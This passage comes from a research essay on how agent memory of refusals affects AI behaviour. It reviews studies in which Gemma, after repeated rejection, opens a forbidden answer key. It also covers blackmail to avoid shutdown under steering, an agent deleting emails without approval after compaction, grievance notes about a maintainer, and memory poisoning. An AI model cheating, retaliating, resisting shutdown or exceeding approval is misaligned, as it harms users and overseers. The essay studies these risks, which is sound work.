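| Grievance note about the maintainer | 72 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.57 |
| Record of the same refusal | 72 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| "Ran the map library's tests, all passed" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| "Changed the blog's header image" | 240 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three-day-old grievance note easily outranks the hour-old routine note. Even if its recency were zero, it would score 2.0 and still rank higher. It also outranks the record of the same refusal, but only because the model rated an accusation as more important than a closed pull request. If the context has room for only one note, the agent gets the accusation without the reason for the refusal.

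Retrieving the grievance note then resets its clock, even if the agent reads the note and ignores it. The record continues to age. Three days later, the note's recency before rescaling is back at 0.70, but the record's has dropped to 0.49. If the agent came across the maintainer's name every day, the note's recency would never fall below 0.88. If nothing prompted the agent to retrieve the note for a month, it would fall to 0.03.

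According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme. SSGM uses a more elaborate formula to fade old notes, but it also measures time from the last successful retrieval. A grievance that an agent kept retrieving would therefore still count as recent, even in a framework meant to keep memory accurate.

OpenClaw uses the same three factors but multiplies them. According to OpenClaw's *Memory search*, a daily note loses half its weight every 30 days, counted from the note's date, so reading the note does not restore its weight. A three-day-old grievance note would still have 93% of its original weight. The search also favours varied results, so five complaints about one maintainer are less likely to crowd out everything else.

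But recall can have a more lasting effect in OpenClaw, because it helps decide which daily notes the nightly process copies into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw ranks the notes by a score that gives 24% of the weight to how often a note has come up and 15% to how many different queries have surfaced it. A grievance note that keeps turning up in searches could therefore become permanent, provided it passes the checks on where it came from. Entries in MEMORY.md never lose weight with age. They can also carry trigger phrases, such as a maintainer's name, and when a message closely matches one, the scaffold can add the entry to the context without the agent searching for it.

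OpenClaw does prevent one kind of feedback by marking text that came from memory, so that the nightly process won't save it again as something new. In the words of the design document, "A fact recalled one hundred times stays one fact." But the agent can still write a new complaint after each encounter with the maintainer.

### Why forgetting refusals would backfire

Even if stored refusals are dangerous, an agent has to remember a refusal to respect it. If it deletes refusals or lets them fade quickly, it will ask again. The maintainer would have to refuse the same request every few days, which could look much like harassment to them, even though the agent had no record of any dispute.

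An agent can lose a user's instruction during compaction, the summarising of a conversation that has grown too long for the context. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first, but a summary then drops the instruction and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user prompts the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

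Summaries seem especially likely to lose this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. In a test with three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agent could recover the goal by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

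An agent that forgets in this way remembers its task but not the limits on it. The rules in these studies came from users, whereas a refusal usually comes from someone else. But a refusal such as "please don't send us more of these" also limits what the agent should do, and there is little reason to expect summaries to preserve it more reliably.

Instead of keeping its own memory of refusals, an agent could look up its closed pull requests on GitHub before opening a new one. This would work for an identical patch, as long as something prompts the agent to check. It works less well when a maintainer has asked the agent to stay away from a whole project, because that request may be in a comment on an old thread that the agent has no reason to reopen.

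The agent needs to keep only what it asked for, who refused, the reason they gave and how far the refusal extends. It can respect the decision without speculating about the maintainer's character.

### Keeping the fact and dropping the accusation

A typed event log is one way to record and recall a refusal. The agent gives each entry a fixed type, and a program rather than a model produces the summary that later sessions read. Malo and Qiu (2026), in *PROJECTMEM*, describe such a system for coding agents. Its types are issue, attempt, fix, decision and note, and the agent marks each attempt as having worked, failed or partly worked. The software only adds to the log. After every new entry it rebuilds the summary by fixed rules, so the summary can't drift through repeated rewriting.

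The system, called projectmem, also has a check that an agent should run before editing a file. The check lists attempts on that file that failed in the last 30 days. Three or more failures raise the warning level from "warn" to "block", although by default even "block" is only advice. The same design would suit refusals well, because each further refusal would strengthen the warning against asking again and so discourage escalation. But the 30-day limit would have to be removed, because otherwise the agent could ask again every month.

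projectmem has no type for refusals, so a designer would have to add one, with separate fields for the request, the person who decided, the reason and the scope. Even then, every event includes a free-text summary, and an agent could write "closed out of insecurity" there. The fixed fields would preserve the reason alongside the accusation, but keeping the accusation out would take a further rule, such as leaving free text out of the summary.

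The evidence for projectmem is also limited. Malo and Qiu logged 3,228 events from their own work on 27 projects over six months. Of 427 issues with a recorded fix, 86 had at least one failed attempt before the fix that a later check could have brought up. They did not measure whether warnings stopped agents from repeating failures.

Two of their other findings suggest problems for a log of refusals. An agent can mark a new decision as replacing an old one, but only 9 of 390 decisions had such a link before the agents' standing instructions described the feature. In the 17 days after, 4 of 119 did. If a maintainer changed the project's AI policy, the old refusal could easily remain in the summary beside the new rule. The system also shares lessons between projects that use the same library, and 29 of the 46 lessons in one such store were under the wrong library, mostly because packages had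 names like "build" and "match". A refusal filed under the wrong library could keep an agent away from a project that had never turned it down.

Quoting the maintainer's stated reason word for word is simpler. A later session could then distinguish the maintainer's words from the agent's interpretation, a distinction that the systems Zhan and Guo tested tended to lose. However, OpenClaw stops web pages from planting instructions in MEMORY.md by barring untrusted text from the file, and this can also keep the quotation out. In its July 2026 design document, OpenClaw acknowledged that when an agent wrote something based on web content during its user's turn, the scaffold treated the result as the agent's own. The agent's paraphrase, including any insult, could therefore have qualified for long-term memory even though the maintainer's exact words would have been ineligible.

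A quotation can also mislead, since people sometimes give false or incomplete reasons. *Manufactured Confidence* concludes that no single memory should be enough to justify an action. For a refusal, the agent can usually get a second source by rereading the original thread before it does anything that affects the maintainer.

Expiry dates are useful for refusals that were never meant to last. For notes that affect later actions, OpenClaw recommends recording who the source is, what to avoid, and when the note expires or what would make the action acceptable. The map library entry might then read, "Don't work on issues with the newcomer label. Source: maintainer, 12 May. Acceptable if the label is removed. Reread the policy in November." In November, the agent should check the policy again. If the scaffold deleted the entry instead, the agent would no longer know that anyone had refused. A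 remark about the maintainer's temper could expire after a week without losing anything useful.

Even a well-written entry may have little effect if it appears in the context long before the agent decides what to do. OpenClaw cites a benchmark, PrefEval, in which models stopped following a preference after a few turns, even though it was still in the context. Repeating the instruction close to the request worked better. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting such limits and storing them separately from the summary. A scaffold could then show them to the agent again just before it opens a pull request or posts a comment.

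## What a history of rejection does to a model's behaviour

A note about a refusal can drive escalation only if putting it back in the context changes what the model does. In the closest experiments, researchers repeatedly reject a model's work within one conversation, without using stored notes, and measure how its replies and actions change. Two 2026 studies of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, go furthest. Both measure "frustration", which here means either wording that another model rates as frustrated or a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany such wording. Neither measure shows that the model feels anything.

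### Seven rejections in a row

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks and told them their answers were wrong, whatever they replied. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without ever producing 150. The prompt falsely stated that a solution existed. Other tasks were ordinary requests that people had made to real chatbots. Most of the rejections were neutral, for example "Still wrong. Think harder." The conversations lasted three to eight turns.

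A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative expression in each reply and rated it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a breakdown). Making many attempts counted as frustration only if the wording was explicitly emotional. As a check, GPT-5-mini re-scored 260 replies, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of the originals.

In the eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of runs with Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in its family, scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. At the top of the scale, its replies degenerated into capital letters and strings of crying emojis.

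Three variations on the puzzle conversations help explain the rise.

| What the context contained | Frustration on impossible puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rejections and the model's own earlier replies | About 80% of replies scored 5 or higher by turn 5 |
| Neutral messages such as "Continue" in place of rejections | Average stayed flat at about 1.7 |
| Rejections, with the model's earlier replies hidden | Average rose from 1.7 to 3.4; about 14% scored 5 or higher by turn 5 |
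| The whole history pasted into a single message | Average reached 5.7; 77% scored 5 or higher by turn 8 |

An impossible puzzle made Gemma's replies more frustrated only when its answers were also rejected. The rejections had a much larger effect when the model's own earlier replies were also in its context. Each frustrated reply became part of the text that the model continued from, which made another frustrated reply more likely.

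This language was mostly about Gemma itself, and the replies included apologies, statements that it was a failure and requests for help. Soligo and colleagues also used an auditor model to try to provoke four emotions in a range of open models. Gemma scored highest for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger. Most of Gemma's replies would not qualify as grievance notes, in which the writer blames somebody else.

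A few replies from other models came closer. After repeated rejections, Grok 4.1 suggested that the user was "looping me to force a specific response" and told them to drop the pretence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that the user was testing whether it would eventually make something up. These were each model's highest-scoring replies on ordinary requests, so they are not typical. Both guesses about the user's motives were fairly accurate, since the user was an experimenter following a script.

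### Training that lowers frustration

Gemma seems to have acquired the problem late in training. Companies first train a base model to continue text and then train it further to act as an assistant. Soligo and colleagues had base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families continue the same partly written replies, and found similar levels of frustration in all three. The later training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two.

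Soligo and colleagues fixed this with direct preference optimisation, in which a developer shows a model two replies to the same prompt and adjusts it to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. They used only 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to a number puzzle. Across all their tests, the average share of replies scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to ordinary requests, which were not in the training data, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Reassuring the model in the prompt was less effective, leaving 10.5% of replies at 5 or above. Training on the calm replies without the frustrated ones did not help.

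Soligo and colleagues tested whether the training had taught Gemma to hide its frustration without changing whatever produced it. They fed the same frustrated transcript to the original and retrained models and measured how strongly the middle layers of each favoured about 1,200 emotion words. By the end of the first turn, anger words in the original model were 0.6 standard deviations above their normal level. In the retrained model, neither anger nor sadness words rose more than 0.2 standard deviations above normal at any point. Because both models processed the same text, a calmer writing style can't explain the difference.

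The retrained model was still bad at recovering when it had to continue replies that were already extremely frustrated, and 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher. An agent whose stored text contains an outburst might have the same difficulty, even if its model would rarely have produced the outburst itself.

### From rejection to the answer key

A model's frustrated wording does little harm unless its actions change too. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested both wording and actions in Gemma 3 27B. They define "functional welfare" as a model's welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with how well it represents itself as doing relative to its goals. The term leaves open whether the model has experiences.

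They first confirmed that rejection raises frustration, comparing each conversation with a matched control that had the same task and number of turns. On the ten-point scale, seven rejections on impossible puzzles raised the final reply's average score from 3.08 to 5.83. Four rejections of answers to ordinary requests had a larger effect, raising it from 0.33 to 4.58. The second result is closer to the matplotlib case, because the rejected answers may have had nothing wrong with them.

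The next experiment used 72 new scenarios. In each, the model received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit. The model misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections.

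Almost all of the increase came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points more often after rejection. In one run, it wrote that it had exhausted all logical approaches and added, "I will now use the file-reading tool to access the answer key."

This result is the strongest evidence that a history of rejection can lead a model to break rules. The difference between the two conditions was whether the earlier messages rejected the model's work. Nobody had edited the model's internal activity or told it to be angry.

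### Frustration that does not show in the text

Jhaveri and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the reply just before each chance to misbehave, using probes that measure the model's internal activity. To build a probe, they subtracted the model's average activity in calm conversations from its average in frustrated ones and treated the difference as a direction. The probe's reading is how far the model's current activity lies along that direction. They built one probe for frustration and another for desperation, using separate stories about setbacks that contained no misbehaviour.

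Both probes predicted rule-breaking, even after an adjustment for the number of rejections. In simplified form, the relationship is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 0.27\,z$$

Here *p* is the probability of misbehaviour, *z* is the probe's reading in standard deviations, and *c* is everything else in the statistical model. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by *e* to the power 0.27, or about 1.31, which would raise a probability of 49% to about 56%.

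The judge's rating of the visible text did not predict misbehaviour, possibly because a model can misbehave in a matter-of-fact tone, as in the announcement about the answer key. The judge and the frustration probe also disagreed on impossible puzzles, where the judge rated Gemma's replies as highly frustrated but the probe's reading did not rise significantly. Angry wording in a model's output, including any notes it saves, may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do next.

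The finding about probes needs some caution because it comes from a secondary analysis, and Jhaveri and colleagues added some of the statistical controls during it. They also did not adjust for how far into the conversation the neutral replies came. Rejection did not affect everything the model did, as Gemma was no worse afterwards at correcting arithmetic errors.

### What happens when researchers turn the signal up

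A probe could predict misbehaviour without measuring its cause. Steering tests for a cause more directly, because the researcher adds a direction to the model's internal activity as it runs, then observes whether its behaviour changes.

When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation, misbehaviour fell from 45% to 41%. Steering in a random direction at the same strength had almost the same effect. They used low steering strengths, so this is only weak evidence that the desperation signal plays no causal role.

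Jhaveri and colleagues cite an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues in which stronger steering, towards desperation, raised a different model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. In the test, an AI agent learns that it faces shutdown and could prevent it by blackmailing someone. Blackmail is near the top of the ladder of tactics, so this result is better evidence about pressure on people than results about reading an answer key. But the researchers added the desperation signal themselves, and the scenario involved a threat of shutdown rather than a history of refusals.

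*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) examined both steering and hostile conversation. In 25 open-weight models, the researchers found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, anger and other unpleasant states. They measured it in 21 kinds of conversation. Repeated rejection of the model's work produced the second-highest average reading, 0.72 standard deviations above the mean, behind gaslighting. Conversations about a suffering user produced a below-average reading.

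They also gave a finetuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B a choice between two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. The model never chose deletion without steering. It chose deletion 75% of the time when steered along the pain direction and 13% of the time when steered along a random direction.

The steered model chose to delete its own weights just as often, so it was not taking revenge on the user. When asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering seems to have disrupted the model's usual avoidance of harm without directing harm at anyone in particular.

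Tagliabue and colleagues offered the unsteered model the deletion button in 140 conversations in which the user had gaslighted, insulted or dismissed it. The model never chose deletion in 560 trials, even though such conversations activate the pain direction. Deleting family photos is extreme, and the model might have chosen a milder act if offered one. Still, the result shows that hostile text can have a much weaker effect than steering.

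### The same history, read by different models

After finetuning, a model might break fewer rules simply because its own calmer replies make for a calmer conversation. To rule this out, Jhaveri and colleagues took histories with seven rejections that the original Gemma had generated and gave the same text to five finetuned versions. The original broke the rules in 65% of these tests. The table shows how much each finetuned version's rate differed from the original's, in percentage points.

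| Finetuning data | Misbehaviour after seven rejections | Part specific to rejection | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmly narrated maths solutions, plus practice finding errors | −18.5 | No clear change | Slightly better |
| Neutrally narrated solutions, plus the same practice | −16.3 | No clear change | About the same |
| Calmly narrated solutions only | −11.7 | No clear change | Slightly worse |
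| Training towards a joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | Worse |
| Invented documents presenting failure as a normal part of long projects | −39.1 | −18.7 | Much worse |

The narrated solutions were 6,000 of Gemma's own correct answers to school maths problems. The calm tone mattered little. Combined with practice in finding errors, calm narration reduced the rise in visible frustration by 1.78 points and neutral narration reduced it by 1.20. Jhaveri and colleagues regard these reductions as similar.

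The third column qualifies this improvement. The first three versions also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so training had improved their behaviour in general without clearly reducing the effect of rejection. Only the last two versions reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, and both became worse at noticing or repairing mistakes. A model that is less affected by failure may also be less attentive to it. Jhaveri and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and each of the last two versions came from a single training run.

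The same stored memory can have very different effects depending on which model reads it. An operator who switches models between sessions, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, could change how the agent responds to an old refusal without editing its files.

### Newer models

All the results on rule-breaking after rejection come from one model, Gemma 3 27B. In 2026, Dhoot and Shah repeated the basic frustration test on its successor, Gemma 4, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*. Gemma 4's frustration still rose with each rejection and was slightly higher than in other companies' models, but it stayed far below Gemma 3's.

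They also edited six of the model's earlier replies to sound more frustrated. Gemma 3's frustration stayed at the same level, while Gemma 4's dropped sharply in its next reply. A model can therefore have angry text attributed to itself in its context, as it would with a grievance note, without continuing in the same tone. However, the model may have detected the editing, and a note that an agent really wrote might have more influence.

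Dhoot and Shah also compared the models' private reasoning with their replies. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both at once. Gemma 4's replies became more frustrated while its reasoning stayed dispassionate, although the margins of error were wide. They also mention bursts of frustration reported in Anthropic's published assessment of its Mythos and Fable 5 models, so frustration occurs in newer and more capable models too.

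*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), the broadest test of recent models, put 60 models from 13 companies through scripted conversations in which a user pushed for something over four turns. In one, the user insisted that 5 × 9 is 54 and became contemptuous when the model disagreed. Newer models gave in less often, as did more capable ones, with a correlation of about −0.64 to −0.69 between general capability and the rate of giving in. The better models held their position, often while acknowledging the user's feelings or offering an alternative. Parikh did not measure retaliation, so the results do not show whether newer models would ever turn on the user.

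A limited search found no repeat of the answer-key experiment on a frontier model, so it is unknown whether rejection makes today's strongest models more likely to break rules.

### Cheating, quitting and pressing the person

Of the four kinds of misbehaviour that Jhaveri and colleagues tested, only a false claim of success is clearly aimed at the person rejecting the model's answers, and it accounted for little of the increase. Reading a forbidden answer key gets round the task without putting pressure on that person, who in most cases loses little by it. Agreeing with a false statement is giving in. None of the scenarios gave the model a chance to threaten the user, complain about them publicly or go over their head.

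In the experiments, the person rejecting the work was the user the model was supposed to help, which may be why Gemma apologised so much. A maintainer is a third party who can block what the agent's user wants. An agent could respond to a third party with more hostility or with less concern, and these studies can't show which.

Giving up is another common response to failure. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) put a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, through repeated failures under six conditions with 50 episodes each. The model almost never cheated, but it abandoned the task in 43 episodes, each time with a coherent closing message. It may have been too weak to find a way to cheat. Still, an agent that politely closes its pull request is a good outcome for a maintainer.

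In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up more defiantly, refusing to make further attempts or respond to messages containing only "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Soligo and colleagues take this as an early sign that frustration in more capable models could produce deliberate refusals instead of breakdowns. Such a refusal can cause trouble for a user who depends on the model, but it is still a way of ending the dispute.

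### Would a stored history have the same effect?

Some evidence suggests that a stored record of past rejections could make a model express frustration. When Soligo and colleagues pasted the entire history into one message, the model showed about as much frustration as in a normal back-and-forth, so the text alone was enough. A scaffold that loads an old conversation into a new session supplies text in much the same way.

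In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated the effect of text from that of a model's internal state more carefully. They steered a model towards a positive or negative state while it wrote about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched off the steering and asked which zone it would continue in. In five of seven models, the state influenced the choice partly through the cache, a record of internal calculations that the model reuses during a conversation. Gemma 3 27B was one of the two models without a robust effect of this kind. An ordinary memory file does not save the cache, so this influence would end with the session.

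But when Berg and Kaiser had OLMo 2 32B reprocess the same passages without steering, negative descriptions still made it less likely to choose the zone they described. A memory file can preserve such descriptions. However, their effect was avoidance, so by analogy, an agent with negative notes about a project might work on a different one.

Memory also usually restores only a summary, which leaves out most of what the model saw in these experiments. Gemma reached high frustration by the fifth turn about 14% of the time when its own earlier replies were hidden, and about 80% of the time when they were visible. A note such as "closed seven times, reason: too complex" resembles the hidden condition, while a note that preserves the agent's angry commentary resembles the visible one. The agent's comments on the refusals could therefore matter more than the number of refusals, although nobody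 has tested summaries this short.

The break between sessions may matter even more. At the end of each frustration conversation, Jhaveri and colleagues asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator. Visible frustration fell almost to zero, even though every rejection was still in the context. The model's scores on a questionnaire about negative emotions stayed elevated, so some effect may have persisted. But the misbehaviour tests came straight after the rejections, without a change of subject. An agent that starts a different task the next day might have a full record of the earlier refusals in its context and still behave normally until it encounters the same maintainer again.

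A record of failure could also make an agent worse at its job, even without any frustration. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks. The model succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failures took up at least 40% of the history. Most of that gap probably arises because hard tasks produce more failures. When Wang and colleagues inserted failures and kept the situation otherwise the same, success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they inserted neutral text of equal length. If stored refusals had a similar effect, an agent might submit slightly worse patches and collect more refusals.

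The same limited search found no study that carries rejections from one session into another and measures how the agent treats the person who made them. Some simulations are similar, but their designers built in the emotional response. In *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026), agents with programmed trust and caution became more self-protective and stricter about rules after a betrayal. *Sentipolis* (2026) scores simulated characters on whether irritation carries over and treats an emotional "reset" as a failure. Neither can show how an ordinary coding agent would respond to a note about a closed pull request.

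The nearest evidence from real scaffolds comes from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tested whether OpenClaw and Hermes Agent save users' claims and rely on them in later chats. Both did, but OpenClaw saved only 7% of the claims that users framed as personal opinions, and Hermes only 23%. Repeating a claim hardly changed how often the agents saved it, but raised the failure rate in later chats by up to about four percentage points. Repeated refusals might likewise strengthen an agent's belief about a maintainer, though the claims in this study came from the agent's own user, whom it has more reason to believe.

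Stored history can also contain errors that make a refusal look worse. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how Hermes and another agent, OpenJarvis, stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed. If an agent suggested a redesign to a maintainer, heard nothing and saved it as agreed, a later rejection would look like a broken promise.

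A direct test would need only modest changes to the Gemma experiments. After seven rejections, the agent would save its notes and the researcher would clear the context. A new session would bring back the same reviewer with a new decision to make. Some runs would load the agent's own notes, others neutral text of the same length, and others nothing. The agent would need the option to appeal, criticise the reviewer publicly or make threats, as well as to revise its work or leave. Repeated games, in which one player can punish another, already provide a simplified version of that choice.

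## Whether longer memory makes agents less forgiving

Researchers can use a repeated game to control exactly how much of the past an agent sees, then count how often it punishes the other player. They often use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The points below come from *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how an agent's memory length affects such games.

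| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 200, B 200 | A 0, B 300 |
| **A defects** | A 300, B 0 | A 100, B 100 |

In a single round, a player scores 100 points more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 100 points instead of the 200 they would get if both cooperated. Repetition changes the incentives because a player can punish a defection in later rounds, so steady cooperation may earn more than defecting.

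### How long one accident lasts

A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move from the history so far. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains that a player with no memory can use only unconditional strategies. Such a player can therefore neither punish nor forgive.

Suppose A and B cooperate for two rounds, then A defects by accident in round 3. The table shows what follows if both players use the same rule. C is cooperation, D is defection, and A's move is listed first.

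| Rule | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Points after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect only after two defections in a row | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | A 2,100, B 1,800 |
| Copy the other player's last move | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 1,600 each |
| Never cooperate again once the other player defects | D, C | C, D | D, D | D, D | 1,300 each |

Under the forgiving rule, B loses one round's points to the accident, which has no further effect. Under the copying rule, known as tit for tat, the players take turns punishing each other indefinitely. Under the unforgiving rule, they both defect for the rest of the game.

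A longer memory can prolong a punishment. If an agent defects whenever it can see a past defection by its partner, it will keep punishing a partner who slipped once and has cooperated ever since. The punishment lasts two rounds if the agent sees the last two rounds, and 80 if it sees the last 80.

But that would be a poor way to read a long record, since one defection among 80 moves looks like an accident. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) derives how many defections *k* a player should forgive in *h* rounds:

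$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(h + \frac{\ln\big(p^h/(1-p^h)\big)}{\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)}\right)$$

The player uses the record to judge whether its partner means to cooperate or to defect, allowing that either kind sometimes slips. The chance of a slip in any round is *ε*, and the player's initial probability that the partner is the cooperative kind is *p* to the power *h*, where *h* is the number of rounds in the record. With *p* at 0.9 and *ε* at 0.05, the player should forgive up to 1 defection in 2 rounds, 4 in 10 and 38 in 80. A player reasoning this way has no reason to become harsher as its memory grows.

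Evolutionary models mostly link longer memory to more cooperation. In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), players with longer memories have more ways of sustaining cooperation that defectors can't exploit. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* reports more cooperation under perfect memory than under limited memory.

People respond less consistently to longer memory. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds and saw between zero and four of their past encounters with the current partner. Without any history, cooperation fell to about 10%. It peaked at about 60% with two remembered encounters and was significantly lower with four. The students gave past defections more weight than past cooperation, so a longer record hurt a partner who had done both. However,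 they were less likely to betray a partner with a long unbroken record of cooperation. Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that very long memories harm cooperation, but the longest memory it tested was four encounters.

### Seven models and up to 500 rounds

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever made it also takes 2 points from the other. In the Public Goods Game, three players choose whether to put a point into a pool, which grows by half before they split it equally. The Trust Game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma but has a stronger temptation to defect. Players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but a player who defects alone can get 20.

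All the players in a game were copies of the same model. The researchers asked them to maximise their long-run total and told them each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Games ran for up to 500 rounds. The number of past rounds the players could see was 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80, and they wrote out their reasoning before each move. The researchers ran every combination three times.

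This set-up resembles an agent's stored memory more closely than a continuous conversation does. The prompt for each round contained the rules and a list of past moves and points, but not the model's earlier reasoning, so a defection could affect later rounds only through that list.

Liu and colleagues examined 28 settings, each pairing a model with a game. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 settings, which they call "memory cursed", and stayed at 95% or above in the other 10, which they call "memory immune". The table shows the percentage of moves that were cooperative in some of these settings.

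| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Public Goods Game | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

The labels "cursed" and "immune" are rough. The cursed group includes both GPT-OSS-120B's collapse in the Trust Game and Mistral's decline of three points. The immune group includes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which dipped to 90.2% in the Trust Game with ten rounds of history. The 95% threshold applies only to models that had some history. Immunity depends on the game as well as the model, since GPT-OSS-120B was perfectly cooperative in one game and almost entirely uncooperative in another.

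Some memory was much better than none. The models cooperated more with two rounds of history than with none in all 28 settings, and more with 80 rounds than with none in 23 of them. Erasing all of an agent's memory would therefore be a poor way to deal with its tendency to hold past rejections against others.

Long histories also made the outcome less predictable. For Llama 4 Scout in the Public Goods Game, the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.2 percentage points with two rounds of history to 24 with 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that an early defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the agents' history for many rounds and prompts more retaliation. Runs without an early defection may never enter this cycle.

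Gemma 3 12B's reasoning in the Trust Game illustrates the change. With two rounds of history, it decided to cooperate after a defection to disrupt the pattern. With 80 rounds of history, it noted in round 256 that the other player kept defecting and concluded that "no change in strategy is warranted". It was right about the other player by then, but that player was a copy of the same model with the same history, and neither would try cooperating again first.

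### Replacing the history

A long prompt might make a model play worse simply because it is long. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues always showed the model 80 rounds of the Trust Game but replaced most of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Only the most recent rounds were real.

| Model | Real memory of 2 rounds | 78 invented cooperative rounds, then 2 real | 80 real rounds |
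|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 87.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 3.4 |

With memory length held constant, a friendlier record made all five models more cooperative, so length alone can't explain the collapse. They also cooperated more with this long, friendly record than they had with a real memory of only two rounds.

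The effect faded as the researchers put real rounds back. With 40 real rounds out of 80, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation fell to 11.6%. In the Traveler's Dilemma, they also invented histories that mixed full cooperation with full defection. With two real rounds included, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative invented history and 3.1% after a mixed one. Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time after both.

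The invented rounds changed the model's own past moves as well as the other player's, so it is unclear whether a model cooperates because its partner seems trustworthy or because it is continuing its own apparent habit. Experiments on frustration under rejection also found that a model's earlier replies strongly affect its later ones. A cleaner test would change only the other player's moves.

The same method would work for an agent that keeps notes about a maintainer. A researcher could keep the current request and the length of the notes fixed, then replace some of the recorded refusals with accepted pull requests. If the agent became less aggressive with fewer refusals in its notes, the content of the notes, rather than their length, would be the cause.

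### Giving one player a longer memory

When both players have long memories, it is hard to tell whether an agent is holding a grudge or responding sensibly to a hostile partner. Liu and colleagues therefore paired an agent that saw two rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the copy with the longer memory cooperated less in all five models tested. The gap was widest in Llama 4 Scout, with cooperation rates of 4.2% for the long-memory copy and 32.3% for the short-memory copy, and narrowest in Mistral, with rates of 30.5% and 40.7%.

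They also describe distrust as contagious in groups of three, and GPT-OSS-20B's results in the Public Goods Game fit that description. Groups with only short-memory players cooperated 47.4% of the time on average, but a lone short-memory player cooperated 37.7% of the time when grouped with two long-memory players, which cooperated 5.0% of the time. Llama 4 Scout's groups instead cooperated more when two players had long memories (90.1%) than when none did (82.6%), and cooperation fell to 45.8% only when all three had long memories. One forgiving participant may sometimes be enough to stop a cycle of retaliation.

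### Reasoning about the past and the future

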